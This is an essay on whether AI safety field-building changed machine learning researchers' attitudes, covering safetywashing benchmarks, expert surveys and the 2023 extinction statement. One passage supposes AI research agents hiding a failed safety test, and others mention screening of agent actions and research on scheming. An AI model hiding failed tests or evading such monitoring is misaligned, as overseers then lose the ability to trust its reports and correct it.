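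But the frontier companies recruit from the wider field, and, as Kroll and colleagues pointed out, experts who can easily find another job have some power over their employers. Some researchers also end up leading these companies. Kaplan, for example, was a physics professor before he co-founded Anthropic. The attitudes students pick up today could therefore affect leaders' decisions in ten years, though only a few of those students will become leaders.

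This objection is largely right about priorities. Field-builders would probably do more good by persuading one person who directs research at a frontier company than by persuading a hundred typical NeurIPS authors. It's less clear that they could persuade a research director, who is busy and has strong commercial reasons to disagree.

### When an AI model leads the research

A newer problem is that people may soon no longer do most of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). AI worked with people on more than 90% of the research, and about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

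Automating AI research could weaken the influence of ordinary researchers in two ways. If an AI model can do most of a researcher's job, her employer has less to fear from her resignation. And if five people with AI agents can do the work of 50, fewer people will be in a position to notice a problem and object. The attitudes of those five then matter more, as do the tendencies of the agents, such as whether they report a failed safety test or hide it.

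People still matter a great deal. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the company's speed-up, but Globaia says this came mainly from AI helping researchers. It adds that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training. This may change quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

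A course for students takes years to produce experienced safety researchers, so much of its effect may come too late if AI soon leads most research. A company's leaders could double the share of computing power used for safety long before universities could double the number of safety researchers. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. The true shares may be higher, because the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Hendrycks had wanted over a third of researchers to work on safety, though computing power isn't directly comparable with people.

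Some safeguards depend less on the attitudes of the whole staff. Anthropic screens every action its agents take on one platform before it happens. In August it made more than a billion of these decisions and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. The screening works even if most researchers never think about it, though somebody had to care enough to set it up. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices and monitor figures like these.

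### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Bringing the whole field into AI safety could also backfire. Once funders pay for safety research and reviewers respect it, researchers have a reason to call their existing work safety research. The term then means less, and money meant to reduce danger goes toward making AI more capable.

Sincere researchers can have the same effect through capabilities externalities, when their safety work also makes AI more capable. For example, researchers who worried about AI risk helped develop the method of having people rate a chatbot's answers, then training it to give the kind they prefer. This is one way to make a chatbot do what its designers intend, but it also made chatbots far more useful, and so helped turn them into a successful product that companies raced to improve.

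Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. The title is their word for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. Hendrycks was one of the researchers, and the study worked like this:

1. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
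2. They combined each model's 12 scores into a single capabilities score, using the set of weights that spreads the models out the most. If *B* is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and *w* is the list of weights, the capabilities scores are *B* × *w*. These scores accounted for 71% of the variation in the original table.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings as a percentage. It is −100% if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

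The table shows some of the results. A higher score on a safety benchmark always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
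| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

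Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability, so a company could improve them just by training a larger model. Hendrycks had helped to create one of these benchmarks, ETHICS, which shows that even a researcher who is wary of capabilities externalities can misjudge a benchmark.

The result can depend on a small choice of method. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, had a 96% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that doesn't reward them had a correlation of 20%.

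Warnings from a benchmark's creators don't solve the problem. One test of social bias includes ambiguous questions, which can reveal a model's biases, and a comparison set of questions whose answers are stated in the text. The comparison set mostly measures reading ability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on it as evidence of safety.

Ren and colleagues probably exaggerate how closely some benchmarks follow general ability, because they compared their results with the average correlation between two ordinary benchmarks, 67.5%. A benchmark should agree more closely with a combination of 12 tests than with any single test. Because the combined score accounted for 71% of the variation, an ordinary benchmark's correlation with it would typically be about √0.71, or 84%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to that, so they still look like tests of general ability.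 Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the answers that users prefer, had a correlation of 62%, so it seems to measure something else as well.

A bigger limitation is that the study shows only that more capable models score better on many safety benchmarks. It doesn't show a capabilities externality, which would mean that safety research made models more capable. The study therefore supports the worry about diluting the term "safety" much more than the worry about speeding up AI.

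Ren and colleagues blame safetywashing partly on companies that want to look responsible, partly on the habit of treating anything by a famous safety researcher as safety research, and partly on researchers who describe their work as safety to please grantmakers. Field-building could easily make this last problem worse, but funders can try to prevent it, as the National Science Foundation did by refusing to pay for ordinary gains in performance. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report every new safety benchmark's correlation with general ability, and that they concentrate on problems that won't be solved just by making models larger. These correlations need regular updates, since all the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

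### Present harms and unequal power

Most of the bias benchmarks were only weakly related to general ability. By this test, research on bias qualifies more clearly as distinct safety research than much of the work on alignment does. Yet many people in AI safety have treated bias as outside their field.

Critics from AI ethics, a field that studies how AI affects people and who controls it, think this gets the priorities backwards. AI systems already discriminate against people, spread false information and help governments watch their citizens, and companies train models on artists' work without permission. These harms often fall on people who have little say in how AI is built or used, and they come from the decisions of companies and governments, not from a machine with goals of its own. The critics argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound immensely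 powerful and drawing attention away from the people those products hurt. Transformer similarly complains that company leaders warn of catastrophe and then argue that they must build the technology before someone worse does.

The critics also think the field's ordinary values help the powerful. Birhane and colleagues studied influential papers and concluded that researchers generally defined and applied values such as performance in ways that supported the centralisation of power. If so, researchers could all become worried about extinction and still concentrate power in a few companies.

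In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a broader definition of the field that includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, whether the harm comes from a biased hiring system or a terrorist attack. They argue that the definition matters in practice because a field's boundaries affect who works together, who counts as an expert and whom politicians listen to. They want researchers who study social harms to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

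Their proposal also addresses the worry about dilution, since it treats the variety of topics as a strength. But it makes safetywashing harder to prevent, because they classify research by its aim and anyone can claim a worthy aim in a grant application. Ren and colleagues would ask for evidence that the work improves safety separately from general ability. A funder could use the broad definition to decide which harms count and the stricter test to decide which projects to pay for.

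People who worry about extinction can reply that the two concerns overlap. One hazard Hendrycks and Mazeika describe is that AI could make a powerful group's values permanent. The 2022 survey of language researchers also suggested that one concern can support the other. If the student with the language model can raise her worry about fraud at the weekly meeting, a colleague can probably raise one about racism there too.

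Even so, the concerns compete for money and attention. The NeurIPS workshop's prize money for papers about existential risk, for example, could have gone to papers about discrimination. But among researchers in general, concern about extinction doesn't seem to have crowded out concern about present harms. In the 2019 and 2024 surveys, they worried more about problems such as bias and misuse than about alignment or extinction. The critics have a stronger case about who sets the AI safety agenda, since a few wealthy donors fund much of the work.

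### A community that kept to itself

AI safety researchers also cut themselves off from the people they wanted to influence. Many published mainly on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people interested in rationality, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join the Alignment Forum, because researchers also have to win the trust of existing members. Woodside and Hendrycks published their argument for changing the wider field there.

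David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine learning conferences. According to Transformer, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. The first reason is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to change a field's culture, because people who talk only to their colleagues don't reach most of the field.

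This separation damaged the safety community's reputation. Krueger told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

It may have damaged the research too. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, keep reinventing methods that already exist. Transformer also describes a paper about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compares this research to studies from about 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did. It warns that a close-knit group of researchers who expect AI to misbehave could make the same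 mistake.

Money and friendship make the problem worse. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups that work on the effects of very powerful AI. Many of the researchers, funders and company employees in the San Francisco area are friends, housemates or couples. A young researcher might hesitate to criticise an idea that her funder and friends all believe. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer isn't obviously hostile to this community.

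Safety researchers defend their habits mainly by citing speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". NeurIPS's own experiments also showed that peer review is unreliable. Most machine learning researchers now post their work online before anyone reviews it, and the discussions on LessWrong are often quicker and more detailed than a conference review.

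These are good reasons not to wait for a conference, but they don't justify ignoring the rest of the field. A researcher can post a paper today and still cite earlier work, run standard comparisons and write it so that a NeurIPS author can check it. The complaint about insularity therefore supports much of what Woodside and Hendrycks proposed, such as benchmarks and prizes that machine learning researchers would recognise. It also means that the safety community had to change its own culture along with that of the wider field.

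### Which objections deny that culture matters?

Only the competition objection implies that researchers' culture doesn't matter much, and it is weaker if rivals can check that the others are keeping their promises. Research led by AI could eventually make that culture matter less too, by leaving fewer researchers to influence. The objections about concentrated decisions and insularity concern whose culture needs to change, which is the frontier companies' in the first case and the safety community's in the second. The critics from AI ethics dispute which concern should come first in that culture. People who worry about dilution accept that culture affects research, but fear that researchers will adopt the word "safety" without doing anything to make AI safer.

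## Did researchers' attitudes change after 2022?

The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI closed about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next year, many people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss how to regulate it. At least some of this probably affected what machine learning researchers thought.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted that October, is the best evidence of whether researchers' attitudes changed, because almost all of its questions were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Later surveys used different questions and sampled different people, so if their results differ from those of 2022, that may not mean anyone changed their mind.

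### The 2023 survey and the missing 2024 results

In 2023 the organisers again contacted authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and added those from ICLR, two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American, and 2,778 (roughly one in seven) responded.

Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the changes in this table.

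| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% |
| Share giving at least a 10% chance of this through loss of control | – | 50% | 51% |
| 10% chance that machines outperform people at every task | – | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
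| 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its results don't seem to have come out. In July 2025 a forum user asked for newer figures (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". By January 2026 the AI Impacts blog had published an explanation of its methods and a new analysis of the 2023 data, but nothing from the 2024 survey. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still used the 2023 survey as the latest in the series.

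The comparable figures therefore stop in October 2023. They can show how researchers reacted to the first year of ChatGPT, but not to anything in the three years after that.

### The estimated chance of catastrophe

The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys, but worry had already grown between 2016 and 2022 without changing the median.

The share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10% is more informative. On the question about people losing control of AI, it was 50% in 2022 and 51% in 2023. Few people answered that question in 2022, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about ten, but a larger change is unlikely.

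Survey responses show no sign of a surge in concern between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in several ways, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. The equivalent shares in 2022 were 48% for an extremely bad outcome and 50% for loss of control. The lowest 2023 figure is below both, which might reflect the wording of one question or a slight drop in concern.

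The mean answers of 14% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023 don't show that researchers became more worried, because they come from different questions. The 2022 figure is from the question about the long-run impact of machines that outperform people at everything. The 2023 figure, which Kestin and Soares note, is from the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment.

Dropout could still hide a real increase, because far more people abandoned the survey in 2022 than in 2023. If all of them would have put the chance of disaster from losing control of AI below 10%, the share giving at least 10% would have risen from 36% to 48%. That assumption is extreme, but a milder version could hide a rise of several percentage points.

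In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

A later survey by Bao and others found the same mixture of hope and worry. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of groups whose members tend to answer in similar ways. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results, including a comparison with the public:

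| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Bao and colleagues called people ambivalent if they saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. This was the largest group of scientists, twice the size of the group with a simply positive view. It would be a mistake to treat the 41% as an update to the AI Impacts figures, because the two surveys probably reached different people. Bao and colleagues wrote to corresponding authors listed in Web of Science, an index of academic publications, and many of these scientists probably never submit to NeurIPS. About 8% of the people they contacted replied. A person can also see high risks in AI because of fraud or unemployment without expecting a catastrophe.

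People who specialise in the risks of AI were more alarmed. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports on a Delphi study of 272 experts from industry, universities, government and elsewhere. In a Delphi study, experts typically answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then reconsider their own. According to MIT Sloan, the experts judged the catastrophic risks from AI to be far above what people normally tolerate from other hazards. Experts on AI risk presumably took the subject seriously to begin with, so their answers are weak evidence of what the typical NeurIPS author thinks, though they may be good evidence about the risks.

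Researchers' estimates of the risk therefore appear to have hardly changed in the year after ChatGPT's release. They were already high in 2022, considering that most of the respondents were helping to develop the technology.

### Priority for safety research

Support for safety research had risen well before ChatGPT. It grew from a minority of respondents to a large majority, and by 2022 over two thirds wanted society to give such research more priority. Grace and colleagues again found broad agreement with this view in 2023.

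In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents on issues that AI researchers felt the public discussion represented badly. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred.

The AAAI result can't be used to extend the trend, because AAAI's members are a different population and respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were never given a choice between pursuing AGI and prioritizing an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. The choice is also easy for many researchers, since someone who designs software for scheduling trains isn't pursuing AGI and gives up nothing by prioritizing that balance. Nor is that option purely about safety, since a dangerous system could have an acceptable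 balance if its benefits were large enough.

To measure safety culture, a survey would have to make researchers choose between safety and the things they compete for. For example, it could ask whether they would accept a three-month delay to their next paper to test a model for misuse, or whether they would hire a candidate with two good safety papers over one with three papers that beat a benchmark. Neither the AAAI survey nor the question about society's priorities does this. Researchers can want society to spend more on safety without being willing to make sacrifices in their own work.

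### How soon researchers expect advanced AI

The clearest change was that researchers expected AI to progress faster. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 that date moved to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Measured from the date of each survey, the wait was about 45 years in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

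Grace and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the 13-year shift and found this very unlikely (*p* = 0.0001). The test covered only respondents who were asked to name years rather than probabilities, a format that again produced earlier forecasts. In 2023 this group's forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the other group's after 34. Even 34 years is shorter than the 2022 forecast of 37 years for both groups combined, so the change was large enough to show up despite the big framing effect.

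The forecast may also have moved earlier because different people responded. In all three surveys, people who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines significantly sooner than people who took theirs in North America. If a larger share of respondents had Asian degrees in 2023, the combined forecast would have moved earlier even if no one had changed their mind. But to explain the whole 13-year shift, that share would have to rise by about 33 percentage points, even if the two groups' forecasts were 40 years apart.

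The forecast for machines that could do every occupation moved by even more, from 2164 to 2116. This change deserves less weight because the forecast had moved 28 years in the opposite direction between 2016 and 2022. Forecasts for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, changed much less. Of the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. For 15 of the 18 tasks from the first survey, the 2023 forecast was later than the 2016 one.

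Researchers' expectations about how much advanced AI would speed up technological progress changed little. Grace and colleagues asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over nearly all research and development and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct, the same as in 2022. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task, the same as in 2016.

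There was also little sign that researchers felt progress in their own areas had suddenly sped up. In 2023, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016.

The AAAI survey's results are consistent with those of the AI Impacts surveys, even though 76% of AAAI respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimated when certain machines would be possible by any method. A researcher who doubts that scaling will produce AGI can still expect it soon if she thinks someone will invent a better approach.

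A panel would track expectations better because the same people answer repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started one in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median panellist expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

One of the panel's early results shows how easily people can misread expert surveys. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, argued that the experts hadn't been asked for that probability. They had estimated what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. A panellist can expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario without thinking it has a 23% chance of happening. The institute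 corrected its report.

The panel also disagreed about how soon AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. A quarter put the chance of this by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. Many forecasts from 2025 were therefore far too cautious about at least this kind of progress, and researchers may well expect faster progress now than they did in any of these surveys.

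### What researchers close to the work said in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) describe more recent and more in-depth interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they spoke to 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI systems that could do AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

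Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees mostly expected a gradual path, in which AI systems first help with programming, then handle parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the people at frontier companies.

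Field and colleagues chose people who had already thought about the subject, which may explain some of the apparently big change from 2023, when the median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely to be wrong as right. They found seven interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops on related research. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety fellowship. Even within this selected group, only 14% of the 182 people they invited took part.

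Researchers who write about self-improving AI are more likely than their colleagues to consider it urgent, so the 80% figure can't be an estimate for the whole field. There were also no similar interviews in 2022 to compare it with. These interviews are more useful for explaining why people close to the work were worried.

One reason was secrecy. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to restrict models that could speed up AI research to internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. The most common explanation was that a company wouldn't want to help its competitors. Another was that computing power is limited, so a company might gain more from using it for research than from selling public access to its models. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers'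 salaries.

Others thought companies would have to release the models because they needed revenue to satisfy investors. If companies don't release them, researchers elsewhere will have less chance to study the most capable systems and notice problems, and academics who worry about those systems might know less about them than ever.

### Support for slowing down

A researcher can expect danger from AI without wanting restraint. She might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still oppose any slowdown, because she thinks a less careful country would take the lead or because she wants AI to cure diseases sooner. Surveys have asked about restraint in such different ways that it's hard to detect a trend.

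Support for some regulation seems broad. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation. But more regulation could mean anything from labelling AI-generated pictures to banning the training of larger models, so this finding doesn't show that the experts support slowing AI development.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, almost all of whom favoured measures to make companies more transparent. The researchers were split over "red lines", which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Most nonetheless considered automated AI research a severe and urgent risk. Some thought certain safeguards could do more harm than the problem they were meant to solve. Persuading researchers that a danger is serious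 may therefore do little to help them agree on how to respond.

A survey from autumn 2026 might suggest that opinion has moved much further. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published by the news site Digital Journal on 7 November, reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The article's summary presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, but it doesn't give the sample size, the question wording or the names of the survey's organisers. Until those details are clear, the survey can't establish what most researchers want, though it is a reason to look for better evidence.

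The results of such a survey depend heavily on its wording. Suppose 100 researchers take one. Ten think companies in their own country should slow down regardless of what others do, 45 would support a slowdown only if every major company and country took part, and 45 oppose one. A journalist could correctly report that 55% favour slowing down, although only 10% would support it without an international agreement. The phrase "slowing or stopping" also groups together people who want a few more months of testing and people who want development to end.

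Conditional support of this kind is common among people in the industry. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down but did not ask it to slow down now. The signatures don't show what share of employees agreed, because those who disagreed had no way to register it.

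*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China on the main risks and the best way to address each one. It predicts that the answers would be contradictory, with no clear majority, but that opinions will converge as the risks become more obvious. Testing that prediction would require repeating the same questions over time, and asking separately about a slowdown by one country and by all countries.

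## Did the efforts of 2022 cause the change?

Researchers' estimates of the risk barely moved in the year after ChatGPT, and most researchers already supported safety research. But they came to expect advanced AI much sooner, and some of the most famous began to warn publicly that it could cause human extinction. The field-builders of 2022 had hoped for something like these warnings, but several much bigger events happened at about the same time. The table lists the possible causes in order, along with two surveys that help date the change.

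| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 to summer 2022 | First alignment courses, Gates's interviews, ML Safety Scholars |
| June to August 2022 | *AI Impacts surveys researchers* |
| August to December 2022 | Introduction to ML Safety goes online; NeurIPS hosts the ML Safety Workshop |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; open letter calls for a pause |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google; researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction |
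| October 2023 | *AI Impacts repeats its survey* |
| 2024 to 2026 | Much more capable models |

### The letter calling for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, organised the open letter of 22 March 2023. The signatories asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the AI researchers who signed, according to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*. The letter had over 1,800 signatures by the end of March and more than 30,000 by September.

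Many signatories didn't want exactly what the letter asked for. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories and heard from 37, including the machine learning researchers Andrew Barto and Phillip Isola. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenarios in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". But they all thought companies were developing AI too fast. Some hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public.

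Several also wanted computer science to change its culture. Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), recalled being excited when early systems did things nobody expected. He said this "doesn't seem so cool when it's available to the world". Woodside and Hendrycks would probably have agreed, but Barto's reason was that AI was no longer confined to the laboratory and had become a product.

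ChatGPT had already made AI a subject of daily news when the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) therefore overstated the letter's effect when it claimed that the letter had started the global conversation about AI risk. The letter was also divisive. Few people at the leading AI companies signed it, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts had expressed concern after the letter cited their work.

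### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton gave his age as one reason, and said he had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He wanted to speak more freely about the dangers. He didn't think a pause was likely, because companies and countries were competing.

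Jeff Clune, a machine learning researcher at the University of British Columbia, called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap" in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. He thought people took notice because they rarely see anyone change sides, let alone the most influential person in the field. Woodside and Hendrycks had expected top researchers to dismiss critics who had contributed little to machine learning, but Hinton had contributed a great deal.

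On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Barto and Russell among the signatories, along with Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote a standard textbook on neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Yann LeCun and Meta's other leaders did not.

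Hendrycks told the New York Times that the statement was short because he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the details of the risks and what to do about them, and he thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The organisers first shared the statement with a few famous researchers, including Hinton, and it then spread to the companies.

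The sentence was news because of who had signed it. Its content was not very controversial, and Kestin and Soares note that 70% of American voters agreed with it in a poll that July.

### What researchers could say afterwards

Before 2023, a researcher who worried openly about extinction risked looking foolish. In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared such worries to fearing overpopulation on Mars. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, started specialising in AI safety in about 2021. He told Toronto Life that he had feared he might come across as an "end-of-the-world street-corner guy" and hurt his students' job prospects and his own.

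In October 2023, Hinton spoke in a 1,730-seat hall at the University of Toronto, where Duvenaud works. Asked what advice he had for students, he told them to work on AI safety. He named Duvenaud among the top researchers already doing so, according to the university's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

The pause letter seems to have changed norms less than Hinton did. Duvenaud was encouraged that thousands of researchers had signed open letters in early 2023, but said people still dismissed them as "a bunch of weird nerds". The extinction statement was harder to dismiss that way because its signatories included the heads of three frontier companies and the two most cited computer scientists in the world.

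Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed that only a handful of researchers were concerned. Company leaders may have believed this, but it's less clear that ordinary researchers did, because respondents to the 2022 survey of language researchers already knew that their colleagues were divided over AGI. The statement may have mattered more because it made the subject respectable. A student who brought up extinction at her group's weekly meeting could now point out that Hinton worried about it too.

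The evidence for this change in norms comes mostly from the recollections of a few prominent people. The signatures don't show how many researchers saw the statement and chose not to sign, or whether reviewers and hiring committees began to treat safety work differently.

### Timing

The efforts of 2022 can't explain most of the support for safety research, because that support came first. In 2019, before any of these programmes existed, about two thirds of the researchers surveyed wanted more safety research. AI Impacts found similar support in the summer of 2022, when ML Safety Scholars was still under way and the NeurIPS workshop was months away.

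Timing is less useful for explaining the later changes, because both the programmes and ChatGPT came before them. But the 13-year shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 looks more like a response to the new models than to the programmes. A few courses that grew gradually from 2021 were unlikely to cause such a sudden shift, and they mostly taught why AI might be dangerous, which isn't an obvious reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

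Any rise in concern since 2023 is even harder to credit to the programmes of 2022, because AI has improved so much. Kestin and Soares note, for example, that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

### Reach

The programmes were also very small compared with the field. Together, the 2022 alignment course, ML Safety Scholars, Introduction to ML Safety and Gates's interviews reached at most about 640 people, or 4% of the number who registered for NeurIPS in 2022. The share of NeurIPS attendees who took part must have been much lower, since many of the 640 were students who had never published a paper.

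Gates came closest to reaching typical NeurIPS and ICML authors, but spoke to about 2% of them at most, judging by the number of authors AI Impacts contacted for its 2022 survey. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, and any researcher could quickly try it.

A later survey also suggests that concern spread much further than the courses did. In 2025, Field found that 77% of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most of them didn't know what instrumental convergence was, which an alignment course would probably have taught them, so most of those who expressed some concern had probably not learned it from a course. The 77% isn't evidence of deep worry, though, since 43% of respondents also thought people overstate the catastrophic risks.

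Small programmes could still have had a large effect if they had persuaded a few influential researchers, such as Hinton and Bengio.

### What Hinton and Bengio credit

Hinton attributes his change of mind to the models and his own research. He had been trying to save energy by designing AI that learned more like a brain, but found that it worked less well than large digital models. Those models could take in far more data, and many copies could share whatever one of them learned. He was also impressed that chatbots could explain why a joke was funny. He had believed for about 50 years that brains would stay ahead of AI for the foreseeable future, but told Toronto Life, "I suddenly decided I was wrong."

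Other people may have influenced Hinton's decision to speak out. Roger Grosse, a Toronto colleague who also works on AI safety, urged him to. But Hinton was already worried by then, and there is no sign that the programmes of 2022 influenced Grosse's advice.

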